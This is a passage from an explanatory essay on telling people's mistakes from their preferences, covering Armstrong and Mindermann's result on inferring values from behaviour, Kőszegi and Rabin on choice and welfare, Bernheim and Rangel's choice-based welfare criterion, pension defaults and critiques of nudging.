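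Observing someone in more situations doesn't help separate their mistakes from their preferences. If we knew that they planned perfectly, we could learn a lot about their values from what they did in new circumstances. But when we don't know how they plan, new circumstances only give us a longer description of their behaviour, and the same proof applies to it.

### Three explanations that always fit

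Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations, which they call degenerate, that anyone could give for any behaviour without knowing anything else about the person. The table applies them to our example and adds a fourth explanation that a friend might suggest.

| Explanation | Rewards on a quiet evening | Rewards when invited | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | Clean 1, go out 0 | Clean 0, go out 1 | Picks the highest reward |
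| Planner that ignores reward | Clean 0, go out 0 | Clean 0, go out 0 | Cleans on quiet evenings and goes out when invited, whatever the rewards |
| Reversed planner | Clean −1, go out 0 | Clean 0, go out −1 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Weak will | Clean 1, go out 0 | Clean 1, go out 0 | Picks the highest reward, but gives in to invitations |

All four predict exactly the same evenings.

If we assume that a person plans perfectly, everything they do expresses a value. This explanation is plausible in the party example, since many people do like parties, but it also implies that the American who looks the wrong way in London wanted to step in front of the bus. An AI system that adopted it would mistake every bias for a value.

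If the planner ignores reward, nothing the person does expresses a value. Someone who cares about nothing can't have a bias either, because they have no values to depart from. But the same planner fits any other reward function just as well. If we pair it with a reward for cleaning on both evenings, going to the party becomes a bias, and the evening of cleaning matches the reward only by chance. An AI system that adopted this explanation would make the value-as-bias error in its most extreme form, because it would have no reason to respect any choice the person made.

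The reversed planner describes someone who always does what they like least. An AI system helping this person would send them out on quiet evenings and keep them home whenever a friend called.

Armstrong and Mindermann use regret to measure how badly a system could do if it had to act without knowing the true reward function, R. Regret is the gap between the best result possible under R and the result the system gets. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible.

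To see where the half comes from, suppose the system has to book either a party or an evening of cleaning, and each is worth between −1 and 1 to the person. Its regret is largest, at 2, when it books the option worth −1 and the other is worth 1. If it always books the party, it risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its average result in the same case is 0, so its average regret is 1, half the maximum, and no other policy has a smaller worst case.

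This bound limits what a system can rule out, but it doesn't measure how likely the bad cases are. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), which published the paper, pointed out that Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved the bound for systems that receive a corrupted reward signal. The reviewer thought the paper's discussion of simplicity was the more important contribution.

### Why preferring simpler explanations does not help

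Nobody would seriously believe in the reversed planner. Scientists often meet contrived theories that fit all the data, and they usually reject them using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about Armstrong and Mindermann's result, gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. We can ignore the angels because they add nothing, and a physicist who believed in them would still make the right predictions.

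Two explanations of a person can predict the same behaviour but lead an AI system that tries to give people what they want to act very differently. A comment under the post describes a system that infers that coffee drinkers would rather not drink coffee and do so by mistake. Because people who try heroin want more of it, another system might infer that everyone else is making a mistake by not trying it.

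To apply Occam's razor precisely, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, its Kolmogorov complexity. Running the planner on the reward function generates the behaviour for any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But each degenerate explanation is a program for the behaviour with a line or two added. For the perfect planner, the extra lines give a score of 1 to the action the program outputs for this person and 0 to any other, then pick the action with the highest score. The degenerate explanations are therefore always close to the simplest ones available.

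We can also reverse a sensible explanation by adding only a few symbols to the program. If we put a minus sign in front of the rewards and reverse how the planner responds to them, the two changes cancel out and the behaviour stays the same. But under the new explanation, the person wants the opposite of everything they wanted under the old one.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation we would consider sensible is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to contain information that isn't in the behaviour. For example, looking at the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to include how much of each price is bias. People's judgements about such things also vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the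 same behaviour in systematically different ways.

This is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. An explanation can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the behaviour. If people pursue goals using an unreliable planner, the shortest program for their behaviour may well contain the goals and the planner as separate parts. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because they would have to add something to that program.

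Even a slight difference in length could matter, because the standard way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program. An explanation that is ten bits shorter is therefore about a thousand times more likely. But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. We could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible explanation and all the others are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which a short program can turn one explanation into another. Nobody has settled which languages are reasonable, and the NeurIPS reviewer worried that these "short" programs might be quite long.

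The paper doesn't prove that Occam's razor will always mislead us. But if the answer depends on a few bits, and those bits depend on the language used to describe the explanations, it would be reckless to override someone's choices on that basis. We could choose a language that favours sensible explanations, but we would already have to know which explanations are sensible.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help either. Armstrong and Mindermann find that much the same problem arises if we also count how long the program takes to run. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate explanations, but it would allow others, such as one that treats everything the person does on weekdays as a value and everything they do at weekends as a reflex.

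### What economists have to assume

Economists have traditionally avoided this problem by assuming that people choose rationally, which amounts to assuming a perfect planner. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, show that even this assumption isn't enough to determine what makes people better off.

People may care about which options they had as well as which one they got. Someone who picks candy over an apple might be happiest if offered only the apple, because then there is nothing to resist. We can infer from her choice that she prefers candy when both are on offer, but not whether she is better off with both on offer or with only the apple.

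Asking her to choose between the two situations might not show which is better for her. She may feel like a weakling if she chooses to have the candy taken away, and so keep it every time, even though she would be happier if someone else removed it. Similarly, the partygoer may never ask their friends to stop calling, because that would be unkind, but still have a better week when nobody calls.

Kőszegi and Rabin prove that for any record of choices, including choices about which options to have, and any situation in that record, there is a set of preferences under which the person always chooses what makes them happiest and that situation is the best one for them. In their extreme example, a person always chooses cake over a painful death, but would be happiest if someone imposed the painful death on her and gave her no choice. No choice she makes could refute this, because she has a choice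 whenever we let her choose, even if she is choosing which options to have.

Kőszegi and Rabin don't take that seriously, and we shouldn't either. We reject it because we know something about people and painful deaths that we didn't learn from this person's choices. Economists usually rule out such cases by assuming that how much people like an outcome doesn't depend on what else they could have had. Kőszegi and Rabin think this assumption is often good, but no choice can confirm it.

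Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner vary, while Kőszegi and Rabin keep it perfect and let preferences depend on the options. Either approach is enough to make the same behaviour compatible with opposite conclusions about what is good for someone. Economists therefore have to bring in their own assumptions whether or not they treat every choice as correct. This weakens the common objection that studying mistakes requires such assumptions.

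### Using a mistake to find a preference

If everyone needs assumptions, it makes sense to start with ones that few people would dispute. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin start with choices where it is obvious what a person wants, and use them to infer what she believes. They then use those beliefs to interpret choices where it is less obvious what she wants.

Their example is a woman who bets on a fair coin.

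| Flips she has just seen | The bet she chooses | The bet she turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads | $85 if heads, $120 if tails | $120 if heads, $90 if tails |
| Three tails | $120 if heads, $85 if tails | $90 if heads, $120 if tails |
| None | $120 on one side, $90 on the other | $120 on one side, $85 on the other |

After three heads, both bets give her an even chance of $120. If she doesn't win that, the bet she chose pays $85, while the one she turned down would have paid $90. If we assume only that she prefers more money to less, whichever way the coin lands, her choice implies that she thinks tails is more likely than heads. After three tails, she thinks the reverse. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one result the other is "due".

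Now she bets for fruit. After three heads, she chooses a bet that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails over one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. After three tails, she chooses a bet that pays four oranges on heads and four apples on tails over one that pays five apples on heads and five oranges on tails. If she hasn't seen any flips, she always chooses the bet that pays five pieces.

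Both times, she gave up a piece of fruit to get the bet that pays oranges on the side she thinks is due. This makes it look as if she sometimes wants less fruit, but she must like oranges better than apples, and someone choosing for her should give her oranges.

We can see how much depends on the money bets by writing out the fruit bet. Suppose that an apple is worth a to her and an orange o, and that after three heads she gives tails a probability of 2/3. Her choice then means that

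1/3 × 4a + 2/3 × 4o > 1/3 × 5o + 2/3 × 5a

4a + 8o > 5o + 10a

o > 2a

So an orange is worth more than two apples to her. But suppose instead that she believes in lucky streaks and gives tails a probability of only 1/3. Then the same choice means that

2/3 × 4a + 1/3 × 4o > 2/3 × 5o + 1/3 × 5a

8a + 4o > 10o + 5a

a > 2o

Now an apple is worth more than two oranges. The fruit bets alone fit either a woman who loves oranges and thinks tails is due, or one who loves apples and expects the run of heads to continue. This is a small version of the reversed planner, because changing both the belief and the preference leaves the behaviour unchanged. We can tell which woman she is from the money bets, because we already know she prefers more money to less.

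An adviser who understands this can respect her taste in fruit and ignore her theory of coins. Suppose that after three heads she could bet on the same coin, with the payouts in the table, or on a new coin, where the $90 and $85 payouts are each a dollar lower. She may well ask for the old coin, but she would then pick the worse bet, which is worth $102.50 on average. She is better off with the new coin because she would pick the better bet, which is worth $104.50 on average even with the lower payouts.

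Someone could insist that a gambler who bets on tails after a run of heads makes no mistake and simply enjoys that bet, and no bet she makes could disprove this. Kőszegi and Rabin prefer to explain her choices by the gambler's fallacy because we can use it to predict how she will bet with money, fruit or anything else, whereas the other explanation has to assume a new taste for each new bet.

The same approach could show why small investors trade so often that fees take much of their returns. If they would also bet that the shares they buy will beat others, they are probably wrong about the market. Otherwise, they may just enjoy trading. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes something similar for machine learning. The system learns how people's behaviour relates to rewards in tasks where the rewards are known or can be labelled, then uses this to infer rewards from behaviour in other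 tasks.

The approach runs into trouble when we can see that someone has made a mistake but not what kind. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes a pregnant woman who expects to give birth without anaesthetic and would commit to that now, but who asks for it during labour. She certainly mispredicted what she would do. She may have failed to imagine how bad the pain would be, in which case she should have the anaesthetic. Or she may have wanted a natural birth all along and been unable to hold out, in which case her earlier plan was right. An adviser who chooses the wrong explanation makes both errors at once, overriding the wish that expresses her values and following the one that doesn't.

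### What else could count as evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for assumptions about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. We can't deduce them from observation alone. A very mild example is that people prefer more money to less. Other kinds of evidence can also help, but each requires a normative assumption before we can learn anything about values from it.

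The most obvious evidence is what people say, but speaking is also behaviour. If the partygoer tells us the next morning that they wish they had stayed at home, most of us would take that seriously, yet a perfect planner could have said the same thing to gain some reward, such as our sympathy. To use the statement as evidence, we have to assume that people know what they value and are telling us the truth. This is often reasonable, although Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even the order of the questions can change how people judge their own values.

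We could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand that loses only if Bob has four tens, but he is playing as if he has them. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and have guessed from his confidence that calling will let him win, which would flatter him. She calls in both cases, even though the two motives give her exactly opposite rewards.

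If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is *below* one half. This would settle the matter, as long as the variable called "cards" represents the cards. The parts of a human brain aren't labelled, so we would first have to work out what each one represents. Bernheim's argument that addictive drugs disrupt the brain's system for predicting rewards uses evidence of this kind, and it depends on having the right account of what that system does.

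Measures of happiness avoid some of these difficulties. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study of English teenagers who stayed at school for an extra year only because the law changed. Many years later, they were better off and reported being happier. This is good evidence, independent of their choices, that the extra year helped them. But we have to assume that happiness, or something close to it, is what they care about, and some people would give up a good deal of happiness for other things.

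Finally, people often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to us as much as to machines, so they conclude that we must share normative assumptions that we didn't get from observation. Another blog post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, adds that we attribute preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them, not just to predict what they will do. An AI system could perhaps learn these assumptions from us. Horter and colleagues do something like this when they ask a language model which human judgements look biased, though they warn that letting a model overrule what people have explicitly said risks paternalism. Shared judgements are also least useful in disputed cases, where we most need help. Everyone agrees about the pedestrian in London, but people disagree about the Allais choices even after hearing the arguments.

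Collecting more data on behaviour does not solve this problem. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for people who learn from experience but misperceive it. Suppose a diner fails to notice half of all good meals. If 80 percent of meals are good at one restaurant and 60 percent at another, this diner will choose between them exactly as an unbiased diner would if the figures were 40 and 30 percent. An observer who sees only where the two diners eat can't tell them apart. In simulations of this kind of bias, with up to 800 choices per person, the best statistical methods did no better than guessing.

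An AI system could learn more by intervening. In other simulations, Biechy and colleagues made one option fail repeatedly. Unbiased people gave up on it, while people with a strong confirmation bias, who discount evidence against what they already believe, kept going back. This difference was enough to distinguish the two groups within 16 to 27 rounds. But whether the method works depends on the kind of bias, and an AI system would learn nothing from it about the diner who overlooks good meals. Biechy and colleagues also say that nobody should fabricate failures for real users.

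Behaviour becomes informative once we assume something about how people go wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person starts out choosing badly and improves in a specified way. Under that assumption, it guarantees how well some methods will infer what the person wants, though it also shows that some guarantees are impossible. Similarly, Evans and colleagues built into their program an assumption about what form temptation takes. This made the visit to the café more probable under some explanations than others, so the program could infer that its agent probably preferred the café. If such an assumption is even slightly wrong, more data can make the program more confident in the wrong answer.

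Without such an assumption, the behaviour seen each new evening is equally likely whether the party habit is a bias or a value, so observing it never changes p, the probability that the habit is a bias. An adviser who is 60 percent sure of a bias, and wants to be 80 percent sure before stepping in, will still be 60 percent sure after watching another thousand parties.

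## Judging welfare by the choices people make

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a way to judge welfare even when we can't tell whether some choices are mistakes. They rely on what people choose, set aside only the choices they have good reason to distrust, and leave any remaining conflicts unresolved. Their framework also provides a formal, though limited, reason to think that ignoring a value is worse than keeping a bias.

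Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, explains why we might defer to people's choices. If someone always takes A over B, and we could get them to take B only by misleading, confusing or coercing them, then A is probably better for them, even if we have no theory of why they choose it. He admits that this presumption rests largely on introspection. He adds that a society that respects people's choices may serve them better than one that lets officials overrule them, and that some libertarians would respect choices even if doing so didn't serve people better.

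### Frames and unambiguous choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) start by separating the options from the conditions in which a person chooses between them, which they call ancillary conditions. These conditions, which we have been calling frames, include the time of the choice, how the options are presented, and any arbitrary number the person has just seen.

We can decide whether something belongs to the option or to the frame by imagining that somebody else makes the choice. If a planner chooses a car for you, a red car is still red, so colour belongs to the option. But the planner doesn't choose at the moment you would have, so the time of choice belongs to the frame. Hunger when you order lunch also belongs to the frame, but hunger when you eat it belongs to the option, because it affects how good the lunch is.

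Bernheim's 2016 version of the framework has two steps. We first remove the choices that we can show to be mistakes, which for him means choices that rest on a misunderstanding. We then use the remaining choices, which merit deference, to rank the options. Option x ranks above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel call this unambiguous choice and write it as x P* y.

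Suppose Norma, from the earlier example with boxes of fruit, always takes an apple when there is one and takes an orange only when there is nothing else. Between a pear and a banana, her choice depends on the frame. If we replace her orange with any other fruit, she is better off. If we replace her pear with a banana, the effect on her welfare is ambiguous, and Bernheim would not try to resolve the ambiguity.

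He treats amounts of money the same way. If someone values an object at $3 in one frame and $5 in another, and we have no grounds for discarding either valuation, owning it is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to them. They gain if they pay $2 and lose if they pay $6, but we can't tell whether they gain or lose if they pay $4.

Suppose a person goes to a party on eight evenings out of ten and stays home on the other two. A program that assumes noisy rationality infers that the person prefers parties. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion ranks neither option above the other if we keep all ten choices, because the person chose each option at least once.

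### Why Bernheim and Rangel chose this rule

A ranking that goes in circles is useless. Bernheim and Rangel prove that theirs never does, even when the choices behind it are inconsistent. Suppose it ranked apples above pears, pears above bananas and bananas above apples, and Norma was offered all three. She wouldn't take the pear, because there is an apple, or the banana, because there is a pear, or the apple, because there is a banana. But she has to take something, so the circle is impossible. The proof requires us to know what she would choose from all three, because her choices between pairs alone could form a circle.

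Bernheim also shows that no other rule meets three modest requirements. The ranking must not go in circles, it must put x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, and it must not imply that any choice we kept was a mistake. Suppose another rule ranks apples above cake, although Norma once chose cake when an apple was available, and we kept that choice. This rule implies that her choice was a mistake. But in the first step we removed every choice we could identify as a mistake, so if we have evidence against this one, we should have used it then.

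This means the second step does not use measures of happiness, brain scans or theories about how people decide. They matter only as evidence about what people would choose and which of their choices to keep. The welfare judgment therefore depends almost entirely on the first step, where an adviser can make either of the two errors.

### Keeping and discarding choices

Suppose a woman picks an apple when she orders next week's dessert in advance, but picks cake when she orders hungry at the counter. Her adviser suspects that one of these choices is a mistake.

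| Choices the adviser keeps | Ranking | If choosing the cake was the mistake | If choosing the apple was the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | None | Misses that the apple is better | Misses that the cake is better |
| Only the apple | Apple above cake | True | False |
| Only the cake | Cake above apple | False | True |

An adviser who keeps both choices treats a mistake as a preference, which is a mild form of the bias-as-value error, and can no longer rank the desserts. If the adviser instead discards the sound choice, which is the value-as-bias error, the resulting ranking is false and could justify taking away the dessert that is better for the person.

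We rank x above y if, in the choices we kept, the person never took y when x was available. Keeping another choice can add a case where they did, but it can't remove one. Bernheim and Rangel therefore find that discarding choices can add rankings, but keeping more can only remove them. If we have kept all the sound choices between two options, adding mistaken ones can't create a false ranking.

The same applies to valuations. In another of Bernheim's examples, Norma would pay $60 for a security that pays $100 if she passes a physics test. She remembers passing 70 percent of her past science tests, but she actually passed 90 percent. If we remind her of this, she would pay $80. If we keep both valuations, the security is worth between $60 and $80 to her, and we can't tell whether she should buy it for $70. Bernheim discards the $60 because it rests on a faulty memory, and concludes that she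 loses $10 if she turns the security down at $70. If we discarded the $80 instead, perhaps because we thought the reminder made her overconfident, we would conclude that she loses $10 by *buying* it.

Analysts can be too quick to discard a choice as a mistake. Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft found that people buy less when shops include sales tax in the displayed price than when they add it at the till. Their analysis treats purchases made when the displayed price excludes tax as mistaken. Bernheim objects that shoppers knew about the tax, according to the study's own survey. Displaying the full price may just have drawn attention to something they care about, such as handing money to the government. In that case neither choice is a mistake, and discarding one produces a ranking that the shoppers' values don't support.

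### Where the asymmetry breaks down

If the same mistake affects every choice we have seen, keeping those choices as evidence of welfare can produce a false ranking. Bernheim imagines that Norman knows very little about personal finance and, left to himself, saves nothing for retirement. If this is all we have seen of him, saving nothing ranks above saving 10 percent. Advertisements that show happy retirees on cruise ships would get him to save 10 percent without teaching him anything. If we had seen his choices both with and without the advertisements, we could not rank the two options.

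We need a frame in which Norman understands what he is doing. Suppose an expert explains the consequences to him without recommending anything, and he decides to save 8 percent. When he can save only nothing or 10 percent, he chooses 10 percent. We can now discard both of his earlier choices and conclude that the advertisements make him better off, even though he doesn't understand why.

As we saw with Norman's salads, Bernheim doubts that a choice is a mistake if no frame could correct it. But that doesn't help if a better frame is possible and nobody has tried it. An adviser who has only seen Norman save nothing has no conflicting choice to make them suspect a mistake.

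In extreme cases, nearly all of a person's choices are suspect. Bernheim and Rangel mention young children and people with Alzheimer's disease. They accept some paternalism and suggest replacing these choices with those of similar people whose judgement we have no reason to doubt.

The asymmetry also matters less when somebody has to act. Suppose the adviser must send the woman one of the two desserts and is 90 percent sure that choosing the cake was a mistake. If both wrong deliveries are equally bad, sending the apple is the better option, with a one in ten chance of being wrong. An adviser who counts both choices can't rank the desserts, and if they toss a coin, they will be wrong half the time. The expected harm from a coin toss is the average of the expected harms from the two deliveries, so tossing a coin can't beat the better delivery. Leaving things as they are can also favor one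 dessert. If the canteen sends everyone cake unless someone objects, an adviser who declines to judge lets the woman receive the dessert the bias favors.

An adviser in this position has to return to the rule from the start of the report and weigh the probability of a bias against how bad each error would be. Bernheim and Rangel's framework uses no probabilities. We either keep a choice or discard it, although they suggest provisionally discarding doubtful choices and checking how much the conclusions change. The framework therefore gives us a reason to be careful about discarding choices, but it doesn't show that actively serving a bias is safer than correcting a value.

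### The case of workplace pensions

How much we lose by keeping every choice depends on how badly the choices conflict. Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2011) worked this out in *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans* for a case where the conflict looks severe. A 401(k) is an American workplace pension into which employees pay part of their earnings, and many employers match their contributions. New employees contribute at a default rate unless they ask for a different one, and the default strongly affects how much they contribute. If they were simply weighing the trouble of switching against the benefit, the trouble would have to be as bad as losing thousands of dollars, on average, to explain this effect.

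Bernheim and colleagues therefore modelled several other explanations and fitted the models to data on how workers respond to defaults. Workers might procrastinate, with or without realising that they will keep doing it. They might not be paying attention, or they might be anchoring, which means adjusting their idea of the right contribution towards the default. Each model predicts what workers would choose in frames that nobody had observed, such as deciding a day in advance whether to switch. The economists could then calculate upper and lower limits on how much workers gain or lose from a change in the default.

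Procrastination can make a person's choices conflict. Suppose a worker, thinking in advance, considers the effort of switching as bad as losing $100. On the day, she gives everything in the future half its usual weight, so she switches only if the benefit is worth more than $200. If the benefit is $150, she would commit to switching the day before but wouldn't do it on the day. Some economists would count only the first choice. Bernheim and colleagues also calculated what happens if both choices count.

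For procrastination and inattention, the range between the limits was small over the relevant defaults, even with the choices from every frame included. When workers foresee their own procrastination, the range is small because only those who switch bear the cost of switching, and for most of them that cost is low. Someone who acts as if filling in a form would cost thousands of dollars never fills it in, so how we count that cost hardly matters. The default itself still mattered a good deal. With a generous employer match, setting the default at zero instead of the best rate could cost workers 2 percent of their earnings or more.

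The range was wide for anchoring, the explanation that the data seemed to favour. If the default changes workers' idea of how much to save, their choices conflict about the contribution itself as well as the effort of changing it. Bernheim and colleagues could narrow the range by discarding every choice influenced by an anchor. Judged by the remaining choices, workers did about equally well under any default. Since higher contributions cost employers and the government money, the best default for society was then zero. This strong conclusion depends on discarding the anchored choices.

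Across all the explanations, almost any default could be best, depending on why workers stick with it and which of their choices count. The study shows that we can keep conflicting choices and lose very little, but it doesn't show that this is usually so, and the range was widest under the explanation that fitted best.

### When the act of choosing matters

Kőszegi and Rabin object that people may care about which options they had as well as which one they got. This objection applies even when choices never conflict. In *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) develop it into what they call the Non-Comparability Problem. When a planner chooses for someone, that person doesn't experience choosing, so the choices they make for themselves may be a poor guide for the planner.

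In their version of Kőszegi and Rabin's example, Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She would love to have all of it, but she can't bear to be responsible for leaving her friend with nothing. In their model, her welfare is the value of what she receives minus the guilt she feels for falling short of the most virtuous option available to her:

U = u(outcome) − [v(most virtuous option) − v(outcome)]

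Suppose an equal split is worth 5 to her, the whole sum is worth 10, and choosing to take everything would cause her 8 units of guilt.

| | Norma decides | Someone else decides |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 5 | 5 |
| Norma gets everything | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 |

Norma always splits the money equally, and she is right to, because 5 is more than 2. A planner who copies her choice gives her 5, when she could have had 10.

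If we ask whether she would like somebody else to decide, knowing that they would give her everything, she refuses, because agreeing would still make her responsible for the result. Bernheim and colleagues prove that adding more layers of choice doesn't solve the problem. However many layers we observe, the same choices are consistent with any values for the outcomes, provided we change our assumptions about how the person feels about choosing at each layer. We could assume that people have feelings only about making the final choice, such as picking a dish from the menu, and none about earlier ones, such as picking the restaurant, but no choice could confirm that assumption.

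In 2016, Bernheim dealt with this by treating the experience of choosing as part of the frame. He assumed that people care about that experience only to the extent that it affects what they get, because otherwise a planner could learn very little from their choices. This practical reason for making the assumption is not evidence that it is true.

In a 2024 article, Bernheim and colleagues proposed a remedy that combines choices with reported feelings. In an online experiment, 2,740 people chose between two ways of dividing money with a partner. In other rounds, a computer chose for them, or they could opt out of the decision. Each time, they reported seven reactions, including guilt, pride, happiness and satisfaction with the money. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight people give to each feeling, then applied those weights to the feelings people reported when the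 computer had chosen.

In the main version, participants were better off with any given division when the computer chose it than when they chose it themselves. The difference was greater for the less equal divisions, so participants' own choices made equal sharing look better for them than it was. In some cases people chose the more equal division but would have been better off with the less equal one if it had been assigned to them. When the experimenters told participants which alternative the computer had passed over, the advantage of having the computer choose disappeared for the less equal division, apparently because just knowing that they could have received more money made people worse off.

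The remedy assumes that people report their feelings consistently and that nothing matters to them except how they feel, which many philosophers deny. But the experiment is good evidence that the problem arises in practice. It also reveals a danger distinct from our two errors. Norma's choice is not a mistake, and an adviser who keeps it has judged it correctly, but the adviser can still go wrong by making the same choice for her. Deferring to people's choices is safer when we are helping to carry them out than when we are choosing for them.

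### Too few rankings

A more common complaint is that the criterion leaves too much undecided. A single contrary choice removes a ranking, even if the person chose consistently in every other frame. Bernheim and Rangel admit that if we kept choices from every conceivable frame, including ones designed to confuse or manipulate people, the criterion might give almost no guidance.

Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with following what the person usually does and ignoring the exceptions. There is no obvious way to count how often the person makes each choice, because we can invent as many slightly different frames as we like. The rare frame may also be the one in which the person chooses well, as when someone finally explains the options properly. Nor can we ask the woman with the two desserts which of her choices should count, because she would have to answer either in advance or at the counter,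 and we would have the same conflict again.

Bernheim's main reply is that a missing ranking reflects the limits of our knowledge, and that admitting this is more honest than hiding it by picking a side. We can then look for evidence that one of the conflicting choices rests on a misunderstanding. He and Rangel also prove that the ambiguity shrinks as people's choices become more consistent, so when the inconsistencies are minor, the criterion gives almost the same results as ordinary welfare economics.

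This is a good reply to an economist who wants a more precise answer than the evidence supports, but it doesn't help an employer who has to set a default this month. There may never be evidence that settles the question, because two people can agree on every fact about the desserts and still disagree about whether hunger distorts a choice or informs it.

### Choices without true preferences

The economist Robert Sugden objects to attempts to find consistent preferences beneath people's inconsistent choices. He asks why a measure of welfare should not depend on context if choices do. He reads Bernheim and Rangel's use of unambiguous choice as another such attempt, one that leaves some of the hidden preferences unspecified.

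Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, defends the framework by denying that it needs hidden preferences. Someone in a cafeteria wants a snack that is cheap, healthy and tasty, and weighs these desires when choosing rather than arriving with a ranking of all the snacks. The desires may be too vague to settle how much taste is worth how much health. If the person takes whichever snack is at eye level, each choice may be an acceptable way of weighing the same desires. But if they never take liquorice, wherever it is on the shelf, this suggests that every other snack serves their desires better.

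This fits Bernheim's view that people construct their preferences when they need to choose, and it explains why only consistent choices produce a ranking. But it assumes that we have seen the person choose in enough different contexts. If the liquorice has always been on the bottom shelf, their choices may reflect its position rather than how much they like it.

Thoma gives two reasons why we may be unable to rank two options. The person's desires may not determine which is better, or they may determine it but we lack the evidence to know. In the first case, we lose nothing by keeping both of the person's choices and leaving the snacks unranked, and an adviser who discards one choice invents a precision that the person's desires don't have. In the second, declining to rank the snacks may leave the person with the worse one. Thoma would still accept that risk rather than override a choice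 on weak evidence, because respecting people's own view of their interests means requiring strong evidence before calling a choice a mistake.

Thoma is less sure about choices that do meet that standard. A vegetarian with a sweet tooth might pass over the mince pies because she doesn't know that they contain no meat. The framework lets us discard her choice and give her a pie, since we are only correcting her view of how to get what she wants. This is still mild paternalism. Many people who oppose paternalism would let others pursue a bad idea of what is good for them, and Thoma asks why they shouldn't also let them make mistakes in pursuing a good one.

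## Objections to correcting people in the name of their true preferences

It is a small favour to give a vegetarian the mince pie she would have chosen if she had known what was in it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein want governments and employers to do such favours on a large scale. Under their libertarian paternalism, a planner steers, or "nudges", people towards what is better for them by their own standards but leaves them free to choose otherwise.

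Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example is a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever food is prominent on the counter. The director can't avoid influencing them, because she has to put something at the front. She also can't give them what they would have chosen on their own, because what they choose depends on where she puts the food. Thaler and Sunstein conclude that she should arrange it in the way she thinks will make her customers best off.

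The wider case for steering people rests on five premises:

1. People make predictable mistakes.
2. Beneath these mistakes, they have preferences of their own.
3. A planner can find out what those preferences are.
4. A planner who knows them will act on them well.
5. Steering that leaves people free to choose otherwise respects them.

All five are sometimes true. But if one of the first four is false, the planner may mistake a value for a bias and correct it.

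### Mistakes and unusual preferences

People make predictable mistakes. In some energy markets, competing suppliers offer the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest when the tariffs are complicated. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise Thaler and Sunstein's approach but accept that these customers are probably making a mistake, because people would rather pay less for the same thing.

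They find an experiment with coffee mugs much harder to judge. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler gave mugs to some students and asked what prices they would sell them for. Other students, who had no mug, chose between a mug and various sums of money. The median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers, although both groups could go home with either a mug or the same sums. We can't tell from the results whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

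The same question matters in law when a town wants someone's land. The legal scholar Russell Korobkin points out that if we reject owners' selling prices as a measure of value, it might make sense to let the town take the land at a price set by the state. Suppose an owner wouldn't sell for less than $712,000, but would pay only $312,000 for the land if she didn't already own it, and the state sets the price at $500,000. If her attachment is a mistake and the land is really worth $312,000 to her, she gains $188,000. If her attachment is a genuine preference, she loses $212,000. Korobkin allows that preferring what we already have may be no more irrational than preferring chocolate ice cream to vanilla.

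Other legal scholars have been quicker to see a mistake. Jennifer Arlen and Stephan Tontrup attribute people's reluctance to trade to a wish to avoid regret, which they describe as a bias that needs a remedy. Yet they cite a theory of regret that Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden presented as an account of *rational* choice. If people are avoiding regret deliberately, they haven't made a mistake, and telling them that they have will change nothing. A lawmaker who sees the explanation fail might conclude that the bias is hard to correct and turn to compulsion. Scholars can also make the opposite error and treat a real mistake as an unusual taste.

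### Preferences beneath the mistakes

Even when someone has clearly made a mistake, a planner needs to know what that person should have chosen. Thaler and Sunstein take this to be what the person would choose with unlimited knowledge, reasoning ability and self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls removing mistakes from preferences in this way "preference purification".

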